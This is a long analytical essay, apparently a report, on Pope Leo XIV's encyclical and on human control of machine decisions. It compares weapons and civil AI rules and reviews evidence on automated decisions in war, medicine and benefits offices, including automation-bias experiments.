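Arkin's argument and the medical argument both compare a person and a machine making the same decision. But machines are cheap and fast, so people who buy them tend to make more decisions than they would without them.

In a hypothetical office, officials decide 1,000 cases a year and get 10% wrong, which makes 100 wrong decisions. A machine gets only 5% wrong, but the office now uses it on 10,000 cases a year, which makes 500. The error rate has halved, but five times as many people have suffered a wrong decision. To keep the number at 100, the machine's error rate would have to fall to 1%.

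Whether this is a bad result depends on what would have happened to the other 9,000 cases without the machine. If officials would have decided those too, at their usual error rate, they would have made 1,000 wrong decisions in total, and the machine has halved that number. But perhaps nobody would have opened those files, because the office had no time to investigate so many people for fraud. In that case, the machine has prevented 50 wrong decisions among the original 1,000 cases and caused 450 among people who would otherwise not have been investigated.

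The scale at which machines work is a weak objection to a program that reads scans for patients who would otherwise get no scan. A missed tumour leaves those patients about where they were, though false alarms do some harm. Scale is a serious objection to fraud detection, and more so to weapons, because a machine that finds targets ten times as fast allows strikes that nobody would have ordered before. An army could truthfully report that each strike had become safer even as more civilians died.

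Using one program for many cases also changes the pattern of mistakes. Forty claims officers each have their own bad habits, so an applicant who is unlucky with one may do better with another. A single program repeats the same mistake for everyone in the same circumstances, but if somebody notices it, the office can correct it everywhere at once.

### What the rules on human control require

People who favour human control usually accept much of the case for giving machines a larger part. They want the machine's speed and accuracy, but also a person who can catch its mistakes and answer for them. They find it hard to say how much control is enough, and the main rules differ a good deal. The encyclical is included here for comparison.

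| Rule | Status | What it bars | What people must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross proposal (2021) | Proposal for a treaty | Autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects, and those that target people | Supervise the remaining autonomous weapons, step in and switch them off |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Pentagon policy | No type of autonomous weapon outright, but most need senior approval twice | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force |
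| AI Act, Article 14 | EU law for high-risk civil systems | Acting on a remote biometric match that two people have not confirmed, with exceptions | Understand the system, notice its faults, override it and stop it |
| Data protection regulation, Article 22 | EU law | Fully automated decisions with serious effects, unless a contract, a law or consent permits them | Review the decision when the affected person asks |
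| *Magnifica Humanitas*, nn. 198–200 | Church teaching | Entrusting lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to AI | Control lethal force, trace decisions and have time to judge |

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to attack people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target, on the area and duration of an attack, and on use where civilians are present. These rules might allow a weapon that attacks tanks in an empty desert for an hour.

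The American rule is looser. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, break off or request instructions. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it before the military fields it.

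The exemptions mainly cover operator-supervised weapons that attack objects to defend bases, crewed vessels or deployed drones. Weapons that select people as targets get no such exemption, but the Pentagon may still use them with the required signatures.

Much depends on the word "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, cites a 2018 government paper that called it a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment for every situation. It may therefore be enough for a commander to judge where and when to launch, without anyone approving the particular target. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the American wording with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies how many seconds an officer needs for each target.

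The directive also leaves out systems that are not weapons, which seems to include software that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous (a person selects the target) although only policy prevents them from acting fully autonomously.

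The January 2023 version still appears to be current. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. That deadline passed on 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a replacement.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns about autonomous weapons, while Senator Ruben Gallego wanted to protect what it already contains. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could lead to American troops or allied civilians being killed by mistake. He added that an enemy might manipulate a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident, so that the host country would close its bases to American forces. Those who base their case on speed should take this military argument against haste seriously.

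The European Union has more detailed rules for civilian uses of AI. Article 14 of its AI Act, which the EU is phasing in, covers "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The Act does not apply to military systems. Providers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Providers must also make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Under Article 14, a person must be able to step in but does not have to decide each case.

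Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are wide, since a contract, a national law or the person's explicit consent can each permit such a decision. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

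A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having a clerk click "accept", but the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. In a case about Schufa, a German credit agency, it held that producing a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Experiments can test how much a clerk's approval is worth in practice.

### Supporters and critics of the encyclical

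Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was an unusual guest at the presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May. He leads the company's research on what happens inside AI models, and Fortune (2026) described him as a self-declared atheist and a billionaire.

In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) responded supportively to the encyclical and said that every leading AI lab, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He listed commercial pressure, geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition, and asked for outside critics who would tell the labs when they were failing. He also asked for the Church's help with three questions: how to share the gains of AI with poor countries, what a good human life looks like when AI is everywhere, and what AI models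 are.

Olah did not mention weapons or whether a machine may decide about a life, but two of his remarks are relevant to that question. He said that AI models are grown rather than engineered like an aeroplane, and that the people who train them still don't understand them in important ways. If control requires understanding what a system is doing, this is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on human control. He also reported finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and said he did not know what this meant. Olah did not dispute Leo's claim that a machine has no conscience, but he left the nature of these systems more open than the encyclical does.

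Olah's silence on weapons is noticeable because his company, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons, as described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. *Vatican issues landmark AI Encyclical*, in India's The Week, noted that the company was in court with the Trump administration after refusing the military unrestricted access to its technology. Eleven days after Olah spoke, the White House ordered national security agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. The memorandum does not name Anthropic or mention the Pope. It keeps commanders "responsible and accountable" but makes no allowance for a supplier's moral objections.

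Senator Kirsten Gillibrand came close to Leo's reasoning when she said, "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm," in a statement reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. She was defending her provisions in a defence bill, not the encyclical. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law without specifying what that judgment involves, so it is much weaker than her statement.

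Commentators split in somewhat unexpected ways. The Week's *AI* (2026), a round-up of press reactions, reports that The Guardian, a secular newspaper, applauded Leo and called for regulation. Russell Moore, an evangelical writing in Christianity Today, understood Leo to be worried that people will become more like machines and put efficiency above human dignity. That could happen even in a benefits office where officials still sign every letter. In The Wall Street Journal, Barton Swaim dismissed the Pope as a "doomer" but granted that he was genuinely concerned about misuse.

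The harshest objection came from Matthew Walther, editor of the Catholic magazine The Lamp, who argued in The New York Times that Leo had not gone nearly far enough. The encyclical opens with the Tower of Babel, and Walther thought its moral was plainly "Don't build it!" In his view, consulting more stakeholders would not have improved the tower, and AI is "unambiguously evil". If he is right, the rules in the table are irrelevant. But his view is hard to reconcile with the ordinary good that some of these systems do, and Leo, who credits AI with real benefits, does not share it.

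### Where the Pope and the supporters of human control agree

The encyclical and Article 22 of the GDPR agree almost entirely on ordinary civil decisions, and a European lawyer would find Leo's conditions of appeal and accountability familiar. Article 22 is stricter in requiring a justification for fully automated decisions with serious effects, which Leo allows if his conditions are met. It is looser on irreversible effects, because a national law with suitable safeguards could authorise automated decisions that have them. Leo's rule against such decisions has no exception for safeguards.

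All of them want a person to answer for what a weapon does, and the directive's principles on traceable AI would satisfy part of what Leo asks in paragraph 200. The Red Cross's position is closest to his, since it would ban autonomous weapons that target people. But they disagree about a tank with a crew inside. The Red Cross proposal might allow an autonomous weapon to attack the tank because it is a military object. Paragraph 198 would forbid the attack, since it would kill the crew.

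Leo and most governments also want human control for different reasons. Most governments want it to prevent mistakes and keep commanders accountable, so they can require less of it as machines improve. The June memorandum allows for this by requiring the Pentagon to review its directive every year to keep up with what AI can do. Such a review would give Leo no reason to relax his prohibition.

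## What machines already decide, and how often they are wrong

Leo XIV's complaint that people are entrusting decisions about human life to machines is a factual claim that can be checked against existing evidence. How true it is varies a good deal between war, medicine and public offices, but in all three, machines advise far more often than they decide.

It is harder to find out how often machines are wrong than what they decide. Armies, insurers and government departments have the best data but seldom have a reason to publish it. Some of the public figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

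### The four steps of an attack

An attack can be divided into four steps:

1. Detecting: noticing that something is there, such as a vehicle on a road.
2. Selecting: choosing it as a target.
3. Approving: giving permission to attack that particular target.
4. Striking: steering the weapon to the target and setting it off.

An army delegates the decision of whom to kill when a machine selects the target and no person approves it. A machine can detect and strike without making that decision.

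| System | Who selects | Who approves | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence in automatic mode | Machine | Nobody, once the crew has switched it on | Confirmed, in use for decades |
| Drones with "last mile" guidance | Pilot | Pilot | Well documented on both sides in Ukraine |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones | Operator, from what the machine detects | Operator | Ministry and maker, with some press access |
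| Maven in the Iran war | Machine suggests, people choose | Officers | Pentagon statements, few details |
| Russian Molniya drone, July 2026 | People chose the site, the machine the object | Nobody, for the object | Ukrainian officials, with wreckage |
| "Terminator mode" test, 2024 | Machine | Nobody | One drone developer's claim |

Machines do most of the work of detecting targets. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *What is the kill chain*, reports that its Avengers software processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and identifies 70% of enemy military equipment. The 70% figure is the ministry's own and doesn't account for false alarms, so a program could score well on this measure even if it labelled every tractor a tank.

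Air Force Times reported that Maven, the American military's main AI targeting program, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These are Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, and the software has probably improved since.

Even a current accuracy figure would measure only whether Maven identifies objects correctly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 night raid by American special forces on the Islamic State leader's compound in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore an arm off a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.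 In an accuracy test, Maven's detection would count as correct because there was a vehicle.

### Automatic missile defence

Missile defence is the clearest and oldest case of delegating decisions to machines in war. In automatic mode, a ship's Phalanx gun or a Patriot battery on land can detect an incoming missile, select it and fire without anyone approving that shot. The crew decides only when to switch the mode on and how to set it.

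Automated air defenses normally fire at targets with nobody aboard. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later wrote that the system had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

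Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in that campaign, so a large share of their targets were friendly. Friendly aircraft also made tens of thousands of flights over the same weeks, and the software misjudged very few of them. Both calculations are fair, because when enemy missiles are rare and friendly aircraft are common, a system can be right about nearly every aircraft and still fire a large share of its shots at friendly ones.

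### Drones that finish an attack, and drones that choose

The most common form of drone autonomy in Ukraine only keeps a jammed drone on its pilot's target for the last stretch of the flight. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that machine vision had been used on a large scale only for this final stage. The pilot has already selected and approved the target, so that decision is not delegated to the machine, but the drone cannot abort the attack if a child walks into view after the link is lost.

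Ukraine's interceptors, used against the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia sends at its cities, automate a little more. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Next-generation interceptors* that one system automates 95% of the interception. The remaining 5% seems to include the steps that matter here, choosing the target and ordering the attack. Another interceptor, SkyFall's P1-SUN Long, can detect a target up to 800 metres away and attacks it after an operator confirms, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026).

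SkyFall told reporters that its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted hits since November, among thousands of interceptions overall, according to DroneXL (2026). The manufacturer's claim doesn't include the number of attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The figures suggest that human pilots still handle most interceptions. A Shahed drone has no crew, so destroying one raises few of Leo's worries.

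In the best-documented case of a machine choosing what to hit in a city, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. One crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for The New York Times that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station and pick its exact target on arrival, most likely propane tanks. Meduza's account appeared four days before the Pope's audience.

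The evidence for autonomy is good but comes mostly from one side of the war. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas on the drones, which transmitted no radio signals. They did find small Nvidia computers, whose unencrypted contents included terrain images and code showing what the drone had been trained to attack. The reporters photographed such computers in the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

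The machine's decision was also fairly small. People chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and that choice put the three victims in danger. The machine chose between objects at the station and then apparently failed to reach any of them. A human pilot with the same orders might also have killed the three people.

It was probably not an isolated case. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analysis of another Russian drone, the V2U, which lacks the parts an operator would need to control it and which observers have seen select targets on its own. Ukraine is also testing such systems in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Nobody has reported deaths from those trials.

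An older, more dramatic story has much weaker support. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar cut their own communications in mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them, with no human involved in the final decision. If true, this would clearly break Leo's rule, but the claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who develops drones, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

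Nobody has published how often any of these weapons hits the wrong target. The rate would be hardest to measure for drones with no data link, since they may leave no video or operator's log.

### Maven and the school in Minab

In the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, AI mostly helped people choose targets. According to remarks by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, reported in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposed how to attack and with which munitions. The Decoder cites reports that Maven, with Anthropic's model Claude built in, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it was unclear how, and to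 what extent, American forces were using such tools.

On that first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths. Accounts of the cause have changed several times:

- In March, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary finding of a military inquiry that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake.
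- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers working from old information had little reason to doubt the target.
- In July, CNN's sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own targeting software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
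- In September, Bloomberg reported that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. It also reported that Maven had recommended the site.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) has a headline that the article does not support, since it lists AI as one of several causes. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, when *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) quoted the retired general David Petraeus. He had no doubt seen many such decisions, but he said only that he believed a human had made the final one.

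If these reports are right, a machine suggested the school as a target and a person approved it. That is decision support, as with Lavender, the Israeli program that listed suspected militants in Gaza for officers to approve. A better machine might have helped. An analyst had noted the changes at the site years before the strike, and investigators found that the note was missed partly because the military's computer systems did not share data.

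### Somalia before and after Maven

Alleged American strikes in Somalia rose from 64 in the two years before Project Maven arrived there in December 2017 to 153 in the two years after, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79 (Bot Mutiny, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026). The figures come from Airwars, a group that counts civilian casualties. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, used these records to test the claim by supporters of AI targeting that it spares civilians by making strikes more accurate, and found no evidence for it.

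Most of that increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. But the share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about one in seven before Maven to more than one in five afterwards.

The Somali figures are poor evidence that Maven killed anybody. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a strict rule meant to protect civilians and could explain both changes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside can compare them with the rest. The article itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from enough cases. But the figures do put the burden of proof on those who say Maven saves lives, because the Pentagon could make the comparison and publish it.

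### Breast screening in Sweden

Medicine has much better evidence, and the best of it favours the machine. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their breast scans read either by two radiologists, as is usual, or with the help of software. The software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

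Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues published the main results, on interval cancers, in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear scan and before the next one is due. Radiologists missed some of them on the scan, and others grew afterwards.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
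| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists in the AI group also made 44% fewer readings, which matters in a country short of radiologists.

The difference in interval cancers, 82 against 93, could easily be chance. The trial aimed to show that the AI method was not worse, and it did. The larger share of cancers found at screening is less likely to be chance. But finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused trouble and treating them does harm. The trial has not shown that fewer women die. It also tested only one program in one part of Sweden, with experienced radiologists, so a hospital elsewhere might do worse.

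Most important for Leo's claim, a radiologist read every scan. The software decided only whether a second radiologist would read it too. That decision may have determined whether cancer was found in a few women, but it is very different from diagnosing cancer.

Some medical software decides alone. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting them. In the trial behind that authorisation, it caught 87% of the patients with significant disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. It therefore missed about one in eight patients with the disease, and their results advised them to come back in a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on who, if anyone, would otherwise have examined them. Many people with diabetes do not see an eye specialist, and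 the trial did not compare the program with no screening.

### UnitedHealth's prediction of how long a patient needs

There are real cases like that of the stroke patient whose insurer stops paying. In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over a tool called nH Predict. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation clinic by comparing her with earlier patients in a database.

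The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override doctors and end payment early, knowing that the tool was usually wrong. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his care after less than three weeks, and his family then paid for about a year, until he died. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that physicians decide by Medicare's criteria.

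In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims but let them pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of good faith. The judge did not rule on what the tool did or whether the doctors had really made the decisions.

The complaint's most quoted figure is a 90% error rate for nH Predict. This is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The figure therefore covers roughly two of every 1,000 refusals and doesn't measure how many of the other 998 were wrong. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all refusals may be lower.

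The health research group KFF found that in 2023, private Medicare insurers reversed about 82% of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed, across all kinds of prior authorisation (the insurer's approval before treatment). A very high reversal rate is therefore normal for these insurers, whether or not software contributed to the refusal. That is a concern in itself, but it means the 90% reversal rate cannot be blamed on nH Predict alone.

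A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The report does not prove that automation caused the rise. The company's internal records of how often its doctors departed from the software's predictions would be far more informative than these refusal rates.

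### Medicare's own pilot

Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, traditionally paid for most treatment without requiring approval first. On 1 January 2026, the US government began its own pilot, called WISeR, in which private companies use AI to review requests for selected treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The treatments include skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery, all of which the government suspects are overused. The pilot excludes emergencies.

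A licensed clinician must decide every refusal, though the software may speed up approvals. Formally, this is decision support, and a similar arrangement would have removed most of the difficulty in the stroke patient's case.

The payment scheme is worrying because the companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when treatment does not go ahead, so they earn more if their clinicians agree to more refusals. Medicare adjusts the payment for quality, and patients keep their right to appeal. Still, clinicians are a weaker safeguard when their employer profits from each refusal, and a high approval rate would not show otherwise. It would be more useful to know how many refusals are overturned on appeal and how often the clinicians overrule the software.

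### Benefits offices

In public administration, the famous disasters are now some years old and owe little to advanced AI.

From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a self-learning program to score childcare benefit claims by their risk of error or fraud. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. An official checked the high-scoring claims, but Amnesty International found that the official received no explanation of the score. The office accused thousands of parents of fraud over minor mistakes and made them repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The program only helped officials decide, and the harshest part, full repayment, was a rule that officials applied and judges upheld for years.

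Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple automation, not AI. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly into 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If a student earned nothing while on benefits and then A$26,000 in a job later that year, the program would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits, and send her a debt notice. The government raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts this way against more than 400,000 people. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

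For much of the time Robodebt ran, officials really did delegate the decision to it, because nobody checked the amount before the letter went out. Averaging income could not lawfully establish a debt, so every debt based only on averaging was legally invalid, even if some of the people did owe money.

Australia's problems with automated welfare decisions continued after Robodebt. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the government had unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024. Parliament had changed the law so that an official had to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling their payments, but nobody updated the computer system, which kept cancelling them automatically. This affected far fewer people than Robodebt, but it is a clear case of delegation because the system made decisions that the law required a person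 to make.

In a larger case in Britain in 2025, HMRC, the tax authority, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country for good. The records often showed a departure but no return. Some families from Northern Ireland, for example, had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, which British border records do not cover. Thousands of the families were still living in Britain. HMRC had dropped an earlier check against payroll records, which would have shown many of the parents at work. It apologised and restored the check.

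This too was data matching, not AI. It is unclear how closely any official checked a family's file before the payments stopped, but HMRC left families to prove they had not emigrated. HMRC paid arrears, but the figures do not count the families who fell behind on rent in the meantime.

Amsterdam built a machine-learning model to flag welfare applications for investigation, tested it for bias and corrected the bias it found. In a three-month pilot in 2023, the model was biased again, against different groups, and did no better than the caseworkers. The city dropped it, as MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025. Few governments test a system this carefully before it affects anyone's payments, and even fewer publish the results.

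### Whether people have "entrusted" these decisions to machines

In war, militaries have entrusted decisions about human life to machines, but so far only in a small share of cases. Missile defence is one that most people accept. Zaporizhzhia is probably another, of a kind that Leo's encyclical forbids. Far more often, a machine suggests and an officer approves, as reported at Minab. Leo's warning describes a practice that is starting to spread, but it would be misleading as an account of how most people die in wars today.

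In medicine, machines mostly do not make the decisions. Doctors remain in charge of diagnosis in the systems with the best evidence, and the exceptions, such as the automated eye test, tend to send patients to a doctor or back for another test. In insurance, it is less clear who decides. If the families suing UnitedHealth are right, its doctors were approving a machine's decisions about people near the end of their lives. A court let the case proceed without deciding whether the families were right.

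The Pope was most clearly right about public administration, if "decisions concerning human life" includes decisions about how people live. Governments have let computers stop people's income without anyone considering their individual cases, and have done so again since Robodebt. Most of the programs responsible were too simple to count as AI, so a rule that applied only to AI would not have covered them.

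## Whether a person who approves a machine's choice has decided

In most documented cases, a machine's recommendation goes to a person before it takes effect. Leo XIV and most governments rely on that person. In paragraph 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo asks for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" of lethal force, and the rules for civil systems assume similar control.

An officer who approves a target chosen by a machine has made a real decision only if he would have noticed a mistake and refused. This holds even when the machine is right and he only has to agree. His signature does not show whether he decided, because he might have approved the target either way. Researchers can test whether people catch mistakes by deliberately giving them bad advice, and several have done so, mostly with doctors.

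### Lavender and the 20-second check

The main wartime example is Lavender, a program that Israel's army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. Four of them said that at one point early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants.

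According to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One source normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm the target was male. An officer quoted in a Guardian report, which Ednews reposted, felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the reports put Lavender's error rate at 10%. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. Checking that a target was male would not have revealed that the program had mistaken him for a militant.

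The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies most of this. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a later statement, the IDF said the claim that its tools select targets autonomously is "completely false".

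The officers are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check what they said. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compared the two accounts and found them partly consistent, since both describe software that gathers data and people who approve targets. The accounts differ on how carefully those people checked the targets. The army's directives do not settle this, because officers at war can skip a required check.

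Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the reports that people made decisions in seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute the army's use of Lavender to the level of confidence that its commanders accepted. If they are right, people did decide how many mistakes to tolerate across a whole list. But they could do that without considering any particular man, and Leo's argument about recognition seems to demand such consideration.

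At 20 seconds each, 1,000 approvals take about five and a half hours, so one officer could finish them in a day. At ten minutes each, which is still not long to decide whether to kill somebody, they would take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour days. At that pace, 25 officers could review all 37,000 names in about a month. If the 20-second account is accurate, the army chose to work that fast even though the list was short enough to review more slowly.

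### How people respond to wrong advice

People show automation bias when they act on a machine's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Most of the experiments test only how people respond to wrong advice, so they may miss much of the bias.

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the armed forces. They concluded that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

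Accurate machines can also make it worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more of these errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a benefits program is wrong in one case in 1,000, an official who handles 20 cases a day will see about one mistake every ten weeks, and she has to be paying attention at that moment to catch it.

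In the best-known military experiment, run in 2022 and reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to view each picture. Most then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They did so in 23% of rounds, and more often when the picture was harder to read. People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. Some of the recommendations were right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

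The 2026 study repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of all trials and the public did so in 9.0%. For only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

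This is encouraging for armies, but the cadets were taking a 12-minute survey for a few bonus points, with no commander waiting for an answer. They were also better at identifying aircraft. In practice rounds they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, about the same as guessing, so the public had more reason to take advice. The researchers controlled for this difference and still found the cadets less prone to the error.

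Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. If training is what protected the cadets, it did not stop them from keeping their own wrong answers, which can also kill people in war.

### Doctors with flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

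Physicians given sound recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The second group received flawed recommendations in only half of its cases, so the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points.

These physicians had recent training, had more than 12 minutes per case and were free to ignore the AI, yet many still made mistakes. But no group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. A program with serious errors in half its answers is also much worse than anything a hospital would knowingly buy.

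Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's wrong suggestions. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

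A person who can see why a machine recommends something can judge whether the reason is good, but reasons can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

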